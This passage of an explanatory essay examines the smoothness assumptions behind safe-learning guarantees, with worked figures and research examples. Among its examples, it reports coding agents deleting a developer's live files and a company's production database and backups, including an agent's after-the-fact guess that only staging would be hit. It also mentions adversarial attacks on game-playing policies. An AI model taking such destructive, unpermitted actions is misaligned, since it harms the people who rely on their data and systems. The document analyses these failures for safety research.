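The composition inequality also applies here, with the next state in place of the hazard. Berkenkamp and colleagues only allow policies with a known L_π, since otherwise there is no finite margin. They use a statistical model of f, since they don't assume it is fully known, and require v to decrease even at the pessimistic end of the model's error range. The agent collects data inside the safe region, then improves its policy and enlarges the region. In simulation, the method trained a neural network to balance a pendulum without ever letting it fall.

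A steeper policy needs a finer grid. Suppose four numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state, L_v = L_f = 1, and v falls by 0.1 at every grid point. The term in square brackets is then L_π + 2, so τ can be at most 0.1/(L_π + 2). The paper measures distance by adding the differences in the coordinates, so in four dimensions a state can be up to two grid spacings from the nearest grid point. Each axis therefore needs about 20(L_π + 2) points.

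| L_π | Points per axis | Points in total | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 3.8 × 10^8 | 0.4 seconds |
| 500 | 10,040 | 1.0 × 10^16 | 118 days |
| 59,049 | 1.2 million | 1.9 × 10^24 | 62 million years |

Raising the policy's constant from 5 to 500 multiplies the number of points by (502/7)^4, or about 26 million. The last row uses the product bound for the ten-layer network in the first section. That network's true constant could be far lower, but the grid has to be fine enough for whatever bound the engineer can prove. The calculation underestimates the number of points needed near the goal, because v is almost zero there and cannot fall by 0.1.

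*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to neural policies in systems with random disturbances. The aim is to prove that, with probability at least ρ, the system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. The certificate V is another neural network. It must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state, and it must fall on average at each step until the system reaches the goal. A positive quantity that falls on average has probability at most 1 − ρ of ever reaching 1/(1 − ρ) times its starting value, which gives the guarantee.

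For ρ = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If these two sets of states are one unit apart, V's Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999, which requires a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead use the logarithm of V, which only has to rise by 13.8. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz bounds for the networks and refine the grid only where that could help. With these changes, they verified policies at 99.9999%. The margin still contains the factor L_π + 1, so a steep policy still takes a lot of computation to check.

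Another way to get a good bound is to build it into the network. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use layers that cannot increase distances, so that the whole network stays within a Lipschitz constant chosen in advance. This barely restricts the Lyapunov function, because multiplying it by a small positive number lowers its constant and leaves it valid. Scaling down a controller changes its behavior, for example by making a vehicle steer half as hard, so Wei and colleagues suggest a larger constant for controllers when a small one is too restrictive. Their verifier divides the state space into boxes and splits only those where the check is still inconclusive. They tested the method in simulation on six systems, including a cart with a pole to balance and a quadrotor.

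A verifier can also avoid extrapolating from tested points. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses mixed-integer programming, which represents a network as a set of equations and searches a whole region for a state that violates the condition. In principle this works however steep the policy is, because the equations describe the policy's output in every state. A guarantee may still need a smoothness assumption for other reasons. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) also uses a neural network verifier, but its robust guarantee for the controller and the physical system together assumes that every controller is Lipschitz.

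### Smoothness in the parameters

Engineers often tune a controller by adjusting a few parameters, such as how strongly it reacts to an error. Some safe tuning methods assume that a small change in these parameters has a small effect on safety. This differs from the assumption that a fixed controller reacts similarly to similar inputs.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, build on an earlier method of this kind, SafeOpt. Let g(θ,x₀) be the smallest safety margin that the system has at any time when it starts in x₀ and uses parameters θ. SafeOpt keeps the starting state fixed and certifies new parameters close to ones it has tested. GoSafe certifies pairs of parameters and starting states. If l(θ,x₀) is a lower bound on the margin for a tested pair, a new pair (θ′,x₀′) is safe when

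$$l(\theta,x_0)-L_\theta\|\theta-\theta'\|-L_x\bigl(\|x_0-x_0'\|+\tau\bigr)\ge 0.$$

The term τ accounts for GoSafe storing starting states on a grid. Suppose the bound for the tested pair is 0.5, L_θ = 2, L_x = 1 and τ = 0.01. A controller whose parameters differ by 0.1, starting 0.2 away, has a margin of at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.21 = 0.09, so it is safe. If its parameters differ by 0.2 instead, the bound is −0.11, and GoSafe cannot certify it this way.

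The steering example shows that smoothness in the parameter and smoothness in the input are independent. Suppose the controller moves the vehicle by θ, to the right when x ≥ 0 and to the left otherwise. The vehicle then passes the obstacle at a distance of |x| + θ from its centre, so increasing θ by 0.1 moves every path outward by 0.1. The outcome is smooth in the parameter, although the action jumps by 2θ at the centre line. The controller a = sin(1000θ) ignores the vehicle's position, so it is perfectly smooth in its input, but changing θ by about 0.003 can turn hard right into hard left.

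Like the constant that Liaw and Plaut assume, GoSafe's L_x covers the world and the policy together. It limits how much the outcome of running a fixed controller can vary with the starting state. The controller with the parameter θ meets this condition despite its jump, because |x| + θ changes gradually with x.

SafeOpt cannot cross from one safe region of parameters to another if the parameters in between are unsafe. GoSafe can, because it has learned which controllers are safe in which states. It tries uncertified parameters and switches to a certified controller if the system's state gets too close to the edge of the certified region. Baumann and colleagues tested it on a real pendulum with two adjustable parameters. GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pendulum never fell. A comparison method that avoids likely failures without guaranteeing safety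 found a similar controller but failed 10 times in one run and 7 in another. Searching two parameters is easy, but a neural network may have millions, and L_θ would have to cover all of them.

### Finite lists instead of distances

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning needs no measure of similarity. The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap. In every state, it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some ε, so it can be far from optimal most of the time.

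The agent starts by assigning equal probability to every hypothesis. At regular intervals it draws one at random according to the current probabilities and aims to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action if every remaining hypothesis gives a positive probability that the advisor would take the same action in that state. Otherwise it delegates the decision to the advisor. It updates the probabilities after every step and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

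As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the agent acts alone only when the real advisor might have taken the same action, and the advisor never enters a trap. The agent could still enter a trap if it discards the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most η(N − 1) for N hypotheses. With N = 10 and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.9%.

In the earlier example, a robot disarms devices by cutting a red or a blue wire, and the serial number determines the correct colour without any pattern. Suppose the robot has 1,000 possible tables of serial numbers and colours, and the advisor always follows the correct one. If all the remaining tables give the same colour for a device, the robot cuts that wire. If they disagree, it delegates to the advisor, whose choice rules out at least one table. The robot therefore delegates at most 999 times, however many devices it meets. This limit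 holds even if the hazard and the policy both jump from each serial number to the next.

The short list makes this possible. If the robot considered every possible table for 10,000 devices, it would have 2^10,000 hypotheses, and an answer about one device would reveal nothing about the others, so it would have to ask about every device. In general, the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε) when ε is small, because each delegation gives the agent a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true. This number does not depend on the number of states.

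The bound on lost reward is much less practical. Kosoy weights later rewards by a discount factor γ, so the effective length of the run is H = 1/(1 − γ). The average loss per step is at most

$$C\,\bigl[N^6\ln N\,(1/\varepsilon+|A|)(\bar t+1)\bigr]^{1/4}H^{-1/4},$$

where |A| is the number of actions, t̄ measures the cost of errors that are not fatal, and C is a constant that the proof does not specify. With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1, two actions and t̄ = 1, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only when H exceeds about 55 million, even if C = 1.

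The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that such models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. It also describes a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that its advisor could not mitigate alone.

### Checking actions or approving policies

CoLSafe-MDP, delegative reinforcement learning and the algorithms that ask a mentor for help all allow a jagged policy, because they check the proposed action in the current situation. If the policy suddenly changes its action, the check applies to the new one. Liaw and Plaut's agent and the grid certificates approve a policy for a whole region after observing it at some points there, so a sudden change between those points could go unnoticed.

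An engineer can sometimes replace approval of the whole policy with a check on each action. In the steering example, a filter with the obstacle's position and an accurate model of the vehicle's motion could block the faulty controller's move at x = 0.3 without any bound on L_π. The filter would have to run on every approach and have a safe move to substitute.

| Guarantee | What must be smooth | What it extrapolates | Other main requirements |
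|---|---|---|---|
| *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* | Safety score of the states | Scores of measured states, to nearby states | Known L, known transitions, safe starting states |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Constraint function and dynamics | Measured constraint values, to nearby states | Known dynamics, safe starting set |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Safety of the mentor's actions across nearby situations | Mentor's answers, to nearby situations | Mentor, learnable class of policies |
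| Liaw and Plaut | Reward from committing, which depends on world and policy | Rewards of a fixed policy, to nearby inputs | Safe way to abstain, known L, independent situations |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Dynamics, Lyapunov function and policy | Behaviour of a policy at grid points, to the states between them | Reliable model of the dynamics, safe initial policy |
| Badings and colleagues | Dynamics, certificate and policy | Behaviour of a policy at grid points, to the states between them | Known dynamics and noise |
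| Baumann and colleagues | Outcome, in the parameters and the starting state | Safety of tested controllers, to similar controllers and starting states | Safe initial parameters |
| Kosoy | Nothing | Nothing by distance | Finite states, actions and hypotheses, advisor who avoids traps |

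## Whether real hazards change gradually

Almost all of the guarantees so far need some measure of safety to change gradually from one situation to the next. Many physical risks do, at least at the scale of centimetres or kilometres per hour. Software risks change much less gradually, and one overlooked detail of a file system can turn a routine command into a disaster. In both cases, whether the risk changes gradually also depends on how the situation is encoded.

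### Risks that rise gradually

In support of local generalization, Plaut and colleagues argue that people constantly draw on similar experiences, citing research from psychology and education. A driver who has learned to brake on one wet road doesn't have to relearn this on the next. This is good evidence that similarity is a useful guide in everyday life, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, which are so rare that a person can rely on a bad analogy for years without finding out.

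Accident data provide more direct evidence. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, combined 20 studies of pedestrians hit by the front of a vehicle. They estimate that the risk of death is 5% at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 10% at 37, 50% at 59, 75% at 69 and 90% at 80.

If p is the risk of death, the odds of death, p/(1 − p), rise by 11% with each extra km/h. The risk therefore follows a logistic curve with slope βp(1 − p), where β = ln 1.11, or about 0.104. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, an extra 1 km/h adds at most 2.6 percentage points to the risk of death.

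The statistical method guarantees part of this result, because a logistic curve cannot jump. But if nearly all pedestrians had survived below some speed and nearly all had died above it, the curve would have been far steeper, with the risk climbing from 5% to 90% within a few km/h instead of 50.

The height of the curve is less certain than its slope. Hussain and colleagues report that earlier studies estimated the risk of death at 60 km/h to be around 80–90%, while a review that corrected for the oversampling of fatal crashes estimated about 20%. Shifting a logistic curve along the speed axis changes the risk at a given speed but not the curve's steepest slope.

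The curve is gradual partly because it averages over very different collisions. In a single collision, there may be a fairly sharp speed threshold for serious injury, but that threshold varies with the pedestrian's age and health and with the vehicle. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2025) therefore fitted curves that also depend on the height of the vehicle's front end. Between 15 and 35 mph, the risk of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% for a car of median height and from 11% to 91% for a pickup, according to AutoConnectedCar's *How tall vehicles and fast speeds increase pedestrian risks* (2024). The pickup's average slope is nearly twice the car's, so a more detailed encoding can reveal a steeper hazard.

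All these figures also apply only when a collision occurs. The hazard of a driving decision includes the chance of hitting someone, and the boundary between hitting and missing is sharp because the vehicle either touches the pedestrian or doesn't.

### How noise smooths a sharp limit

A sharp limit can still produce a gradual hazard if the agent cannot control its position exactly. In the earlier cliff example, a robot stands x metres from the edge, drives a metres towards it and falls if a is greater than x. Now suppose that the robot actually drives a + e metres, where e is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It falls if e is greater than x − a, so

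$$h(x,a)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-x}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The slope in x is

$$\left|\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right|=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-a)^2/(2\sigma^2)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The exponential factor reaches its maximum of 1 at x = a, so the Lipschitz constant in x is exactly 1/(σ√(2π)). For σ = 5 cm, this is about 8 per metre, or 8 percentage points per centimetre. A robot set to drive half a metre now falls 42% of the time from 0.51 metres away, instead of never, and 58% of the time from 0.49 metres away, instead of always.

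This noise smooths the hazard, but it does not make the robot safer. Without it, driving half the remaining distance was safe from any starting point. With σ = 5 cm, a robot that does this from 10 cm away falls 16% of the time. More accurate motors with σ = 1 mm would make that fall practically impossible but would raise L_h to about 400 per metre, so a small Lipschitz constant can simply mean that the motors are inaccurate.

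The formula also applies to a robot that moves exactly but has a noisy position sensor, if x is the sensor reading and the robot has no other information about where it is. The error must vary randomly from one reading to the next. If a map always misplaces the edge by the same 5 cm, a robot that repeats the same move from the same spot will either always fall or never fall.

A careful mentor can make local generalization hold without any noise. Suppose that driving on is harmless up to some limit and fatal beyond it, and that the mentor always stops 20 cm before the limit. An agent that copies "drive on" from before the stopping point adds no hazard until it is at least 20 cm past that point. The added hazard is then 1, so L is 1/0.2 = 5 per metre. The hazard still jumps, but the mentor's safety margin separates the jump from the point where the mentor switches actions.

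### Where a small difference is decisive

In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) argue that the Lipschitz and other regularity assumptions behind earlier safe exploration methods fail in many environments. Their example is driving, where safety changes sharply depending on whether other vehicles or pedestrians are present. A pedestrian can make one metre of road unsafe to enter even though the metre before it is safe.

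Plaut accepts that smoothness assumptions struggle with two similar situations when only one is irreparable, such as a vehicle collision and a near miss by inches. Plaut also says that the Lipschitz assumption in the work with Liaw probably fails in some contexts.

Rules and access rights also have sharp boundaries. A drone may be allowed to fly on one side of an airport boundary and banned a metre away on the other, and a password either opens the live database or doesn't. Because of position errors, the drone's chance of crossing the boundary may change gradually as its planned path gets closer, but there is no equivalent for the password.

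In software, one character can separate a harmless command from a destructive one. On Linux, `rm *.log` deletes the log files in a folder, while `rm * .log`, with an extra space, deletes every ordinary file there. These commands are different actions, so they show that the hazard is steep in the action, which L_h does not measure. The hazard is steep in the situation when the same command has very different effects in two nearly identical places.

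In September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds, according to the developer's since-deleted post, which TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported. The agent had been rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated these links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer could not recover the file history. If the links had been ordinary folders, the same deletion would have stayed inside the test environment.

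An incident at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 involved a permission boundary. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It made a single call to the company's cloud provider and deleted a storage volume that held the production database and its backups. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. With a properly restricted token, the same call would presumably have failed.

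Suppose a mentor deletes ordinary folders but leaves links alone. If the encoding places the two close together, local generalization fails badly, because the mentor switches actions where the wrong choice is most dangerous. No safety margin is possible, since there are no intermediate cases between a folder and a link. But the mentor could choose an action that is safe for both, such as moving everything to a backup location without following links. The mentor would then act the same way in both situations, so the condition would hold for this pair with any L.

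Leaving the troublesome detail out of the encoding would also make the hazard smooth. If one test folder in 1,000 contains a link to live files and the encoding doesn't record which, deleting any of these folders has a hazard of 0.001. The hazard is the same for every folder, but the agent would still cause ten disasters on average over 10,000 deletions.

### Ignoring small jumps

One response is to weaken the assumption. The coarse-grained smoothness of Gottesman and colleagues ignores everything that happens over distances shorter than a chosen length α:

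$$L_\alpha=\sup\left\{\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}\;:\;\|x-x'\|\ge\alpha\right\}.$$

The definition of L_α was developed for the long-run value of actions, but it works for any function f. L_α is finite whenever f is bounded, even if f jumps. Over a distance d greater than α, f changes by at most L_α·d. Over shorter distances, the bound is looser: L_α(d + 2α).

Gottesman and colleagues' motivating example is a simulated swimmer who moves along a line against a current and earns a reward at either end. The value function jumps wherever the swimmer needs one more step to reach the goal, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. An existing learning algorithm that requires a Lipschitz constant as input nevertheless did best when they set the constant to about 1, close to the value function's overall slope. Small random disturbances removed the jumps but left slopes much steeper than the overall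 slope.

A hazard can have the same staircase shape. Suppose it jumps by 0.001 at every centimetre. Its Lipschitz constant is infinite, but with α = 10 cm, L_α is about 0.11 per metre. The hazards of two almost identical situations can then differ by at most 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.022. For a single jump from 0 to 1, L_α is 10 per metre and the same bound is 2, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

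Even the staircase would be a problem for a finite-catastrophe guarantee, because the proof for agents that ask for help needs the harm from each mistake to shrink with the distance threshold ε. Under coarse-grained smoothness alone, the bound on that harm could not fall below 0.022, however small ε was. The 32 mistakes in the earlier million-step example could then add up to about 0.7 catastrophes, compared with 0.03 under ordinary local generalization. Lowering this figure would require both a smaller α and smaller steps in the hazard.

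Gottesman and colleagues can bound the jumps because they assume an agent can move between any two nearby states in a few steps. An agent in the worse state can move to the better one, so the two states have similar long-run values. If rewards are never negative, the trip always succeeds within five steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the two values differ by at most 5% of the larger one. A catastrophe violates this assumption. The top and foot of a cliff may be close together on a map, but a robot that has fallen cannot drive back up.

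### Changing the encoding

Plaut and colleagues treat sharp thresholds as a problem with the encoding. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks, other things being equal. If the risk did rise abruptly above 3 mm, local generalization might fail in an encoding that records only size. But they argue that the two spots would then not really be similar, and that a more nuanced encoding would place them far apart. In *Avoiding Catastrophe* they add that it is enough for some suitable encoding to exist.

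Requiring only that a suitable encoding exists is a very weak requirement. For any world and any mentor with two actions, we can add a number to the encoding that is 0 where the mentor takes the first action and 1 where they take the second. Situations in which the mentor acts differently are then at least 1 apart. A borrowed action adds at most 1 to the hazard, so local generalization holds with L = 1. This works for the Windows junctions and even for devices with unpredictable wiring.

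However, the agent must be able to measure distances in this encoding, and an agent that could do so would hardly need a mentor, because it could infer the mentor's answers from the distances. The assumption is therefore non-trivial only if the agent can compute the distances from what it observes before it acts.

Wachi and colleagues offer one practical way to do this. In their method, a robot's sensors give it a list of features φ_s for every place s within range, and the safety of a place is g(s) = m(φ_s·θ), where m is a known increasing function and θ is a set of unknown weights. The robot must stay where g is above a threshold. If K is the steepest slope of m, then

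$$|g(s)-g(s')|\le K\,\|\theta\|\,\|\phi_s-\phi_{s'}\|.$$

Wachi and colleagues assume that safety changes gradually with a place's features rather than its position, so it can still change abruptly from one place to the next. In simulation, their agent took no unsafe actions and earned rewards comparable to those of several standard methods. The method depends on sensors that detect whatever makes a place dangerous, and on safety having the assumed form. In the Windows incident, an agent that checked whether each folder was a link would have had the relevant feature.

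### What stretching costs

A designer can also reduce L by stretching the encoding. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 makes all distances ten times larger and cuts L to a tenth, without changing anything about the world. The diameter (the greatest distance between two situations) also grows tenfold, so the product of L and the diameter stays the same. For the pedestrian curve between 0 and 100 km/h, this product is 2.6 whether speed is in km/h or m/s.

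The product of L and the diameter determines how often an agent has to ask about unfamiliar situations. To keep the added hazard per mistake below δ, the familiarity test needs a threshold of ε = δ/L. In one dimension, the agent can then make up to about diameter/ε queries with the same answer, which equals L × diameter/δ. If the designer stretches the encoding tenfold but leaves ε unchanged, each mistake becomes less harmful, but the agent may need ten times as many queries.

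Stretching only the right part of the encoding is much cheaper. Suppose X-ray spots range from 0 to 10 mm, and the cost of a wrong decision rises by 0.5 between 3 and 3.1 mm but hardly changes elsewhere. Let L be the steepest slope and δ = 0.001:

| Sizes stretched tenfold | L | Diameter | Familiarity queries per action, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 50,000 |
| All | 0.5 | 100 | 50,000 |
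| 2 to 4 mm | 0.5 | 28 | 14,000 |
| 3 to 3.1 mm | 0.5 | 10.9 | 5,450 |

A designer who knows exactly where the risk rises saves almost nine-tenths of the queries. A designer who knows only that it rises somewhere between 2 and 4 mm saves about seven-tenths, and one who knows nothing about the location saves none. The better encoding saves queries because the designer has already supplied some of the information the agent would otherwise have to get from the mentor.

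No finite stretch can flatten a true jump at 3 mm, so the encoding needs a gap there. For example, the designer could add 1 to every size above 3 mm. No spots fall inside the gap, so it adds at most about one query per action. But if every case is an exception, as with the unpredictable wiring, each device needs its own gap and the agent has to ask about every device.

### The cost of dimension

The X-ray comparison assumes that the two spots have a similar density and location. An encoding that captures these differences needs more numbers, and the number of queries grows quickly with the number of dimensions n. In *Safe Learning*, the bound on queries over T steps is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), multiplied by a factor that includes the diameter to the power n. If we ignore that factor and all constants, the bound gives:

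| Numbers per situation (n) | Queries in a million steps | Share of steps | Run length at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 10^8 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% | 10^404 |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large n the bound is barely better than asking at every step. The problem also arises without catastrophes. They note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for the lost reward of agents whose errors are all recoverable.

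The queries do not add much safety either. With L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 1, the bound on added catastrophes equals the share of steps shown in the table. At n = 10, the agent may ask on about half of all steps and still cause up to 0.53 more catastrophes than its mentor. The algorithm's threshold ε is then about 0.28, so it treats a situation as familiar even if the nearest matching answer is more than a quarter of the diameter away.

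Ignoring the diameter also makes the bound look tighter than it is. If the encoding consists of ten numbers that each range from 0 to 1, its diameter is √10, or about 3.2, and the tenth power of that is 100,000. The bound then exceeds a million queries in a million steps, so it allows a query at every step. Rescaling the encoding to a diameter of 1 removes the factor of 100,000 but multiplies L by about 3.2.

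These figures assume that situations can fill the whole space. If a hundred sensor readings mostly vary together, the agent may meet only a small fraction of the possible combinations and need far fewer queries. The theorem also counts a variable with only a few possible values as a full dimension, but recording whether a folder is a link, for example, at most doubles the number of situations the agent has to cover.

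## How gradually trained networks act

A standard network with bounded inputs has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the size of that constant is what matters. In the steering example, a controller with L_π = 5 changes its steering by at most 0.05 when the vehicle's position shifts by 0.01. With L_π = 1,024, the limit on that change is about 10. Hard left and hard right are only 2 apart, so this limit allows any change in steering.

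### Bounds from the layers

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. With ReLU units, which never stretch distances, a layer's constant is at most the norm of its weight matrix, meaning the most that the matrix can stretch the distance between two inputs. For D layers with weight matrices W_1 to W_D, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, therefore give the bound as

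$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{\ell=1}^{D}\|W_\ell\|_2.$$

Ten layers of norm 2 allow a constant of 2^10 = 1,024, while ten layers of norm 1.1 allow only 2.6.

Transformers are harder to bound because their attention layers, which let each position in a text draw on the others, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. The constant is finite on bounded inputs, but the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. One bound that Luo and colleagues list contains the factor n(n + 1) for a text of n tokens, so a thousand tokens contribute a factor of about a million in every attention layer. Later bounds are tighter but still grow with n.

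If the network scores a list of actions and the agent takes the one with the highest score, the policy still jumps, however gradually the scores change. The agent can avoid this by drawing its action at random, using probabilities that the softmax function computes from the scores. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. The agent usually divides the scores by a temperature τ first, so if the scores have Lipschitz constant L, the probabilities have a constant of at most L/(2τ). With L = 18, this bound is 9 at a temperature of 1 and 90 at a temperature of 0.1. At temperature 0, the agent always takes the action with the highest score, so the policy jumps again.

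### Why bounds and measurements disagree

The product of the layers' norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose the input is a pair of positive numbers. One layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 2, so the bound for the two is 4, but together they return the original input, so their true constant is 1. With ten layers alternating in this way, the bound is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

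Luo and colleagues describe an estimate for the case where the directions in successive layers are unrelated. The product would then be too high by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or about 30,000 for ten layers. In trained networks the directions are related, so dividing the product by this factor would not reliably correct it.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks. Researchers instead look for upper bounds that account for how the layers interact. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained upper bounds between 17.3 and 19.0 for four small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Researchers also estimate a lower bound by calculating the network's slope at many inputs and taking the largest value.

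Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the two approaches in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. They first trained a small network to sort points in a square into three classes. The steepest slope at any training point was 136, and the product bound was 389. A search over a million points across the square found a maximum of 144, much closer to 136 than to 389. The slopes were steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lay close enough to those boundaries to have slopes near the maximum.

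For ResNet-50, a much larger image-recognition network, the two figures were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. To check whether the lower figure was misleading, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes in a smaller network, ResNet-18, and blended them with one another. The slopes on the blends were higher, but by less than a factor of 2.

This is good evidence that the measured value describes typical behaviour and that the product bound does not. It is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, because a measured maximum covers only the inputs tested. In the three-class example, a million evenly spaced points would be 0.01 apart, but in ten dimensions the same number gives only about four points per axis, so a narrow fault could easily lie between them.

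Training also makes networks steeper. Khromov and Singh found that the measured Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold during training in a network with a hidden layer of 256 units, and 40-fold in one with 65,536. Increasing a network's size may make it smoother. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains why very large networks generalise well by assuming that their weights are small enough to keep the constant independent of size. Khromov and Singh's experiments give this some support, since wider networks were smoother beyond a certain width.

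### Policies with noisy observations

Steep slopes in a policy matter if the agent encounters the inputs where they occur. In 2017, Huang, Papernot and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that networks playing Atari games could lose much of their score after changes to the screen that a person would hardly notice.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more recent test that used random noise instead of chosen changes. The policies learned their tasks without noise and then had to perform them with it. Noise in the observations caused consistently high losses, and noise in the actions caused smaller ones.

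The composition inequality helps interpret this difference. Noise of size e in the action bypasses the network, so it changes the hazard at that step by at most L_a·e. Noise of the same size in the observation passes through the network first, so it changes the hazard by at most L_a·L_π·e. Observation noise should therefore cause larger losses if L_π is above 1. However, the paper cautions that the same amount of noise may be a large disturbance for a sensor and a small one for a motor, so the result doesn't give an estimate of L_π.

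Robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions show a similar weakness. According to the review of earlier studies in *RoboPRO* (2026), changes in lighting, texture or camera position can greatly reduce their success. Rewording the instruction does less damage because these policies rely more on the image than on the words. This smoothness is not entirely reassuring, since a policy that ignored its instructions would also be unaffected by rewording.

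### Superhuman Go programs with weak spots

The board game Go gives the clearest evidence that a network can perform very well on average and still make gross errors in particular situations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo, a program playing at superhuman strength, lost more than 97% of its games to an opponent that was trained to exploit it but that amateurs could beat.

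Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developers had made the first by adding positions of the troublesome kind to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an opponent to find weaknesses and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, to see whether the old type had caused the weakness. They then trained new opponents against each repaired program.

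| Repair | Games lost to earlier opponents | Games lost to a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | A few per cent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

In the games against new opponents, the repaired programs searched very deeply, using 65,536 "visits" per move. One of the KataGo versions in the study plays at a superhuman level with about 64. More search does help against some opponents. One opponent beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games when the program used 512 visits per move, but in only 4% when it used 4,096.

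Most of the successful opponents exploited variations on the same kind of position. People found the variations only subtly different and no harder to handle, but the programs did not reliably apply what they had learned from one to the next. The repairs therefore worked locally, near the positions the programs had trained on. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the known imperfections of such programs.

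These failures don't directly measure a Lipschitz constant. Go positions are discrete, and a single stone can decide whether a whole group survives, so even a good Go policy must change abruptly between similar positions. The programs err by changing their moves where they shouldn't, or by not changing them where they should. Ordinary games rarely reach the positions where this happens, so a program's average strength hides the errors. Some guarantees, including some based on asking for help, let an adversary choose the situations, so they can't rely on such positions being rare.

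### Language models: repeats and variants

Text also can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so researchers usually measure how often a model's answer or action goes wrong after a rewording. They have to separate this from randomness, since a model that picks its words at random can give different answers to the same question. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) distinguishes the two causes. In its comparison with human test-takers, language models switched between right and wrong answers after minor changes to an instruction's phrasing or the order of the options.

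Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 language models on 199 tasks that required the right call to a software tool. They set the temperature to 0, which removes the random choice of words, and altered the tasks in 22 ways. Typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, misleading information about the tools by about 40%, and temporary tool failures by about 30%. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, in which rewording requests or changing the set of tools lowered accuracy by 13–19%.

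A small fall in accuracy can hide a larger change in behaviour. If a rewording turns 10 of 100 answers from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 4 points, although 16 answers have changed. The models in this test were also modest by the standards of late 2026. The open ones had at most 32 billion parameters, and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark from November 2026, tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly.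 When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%.

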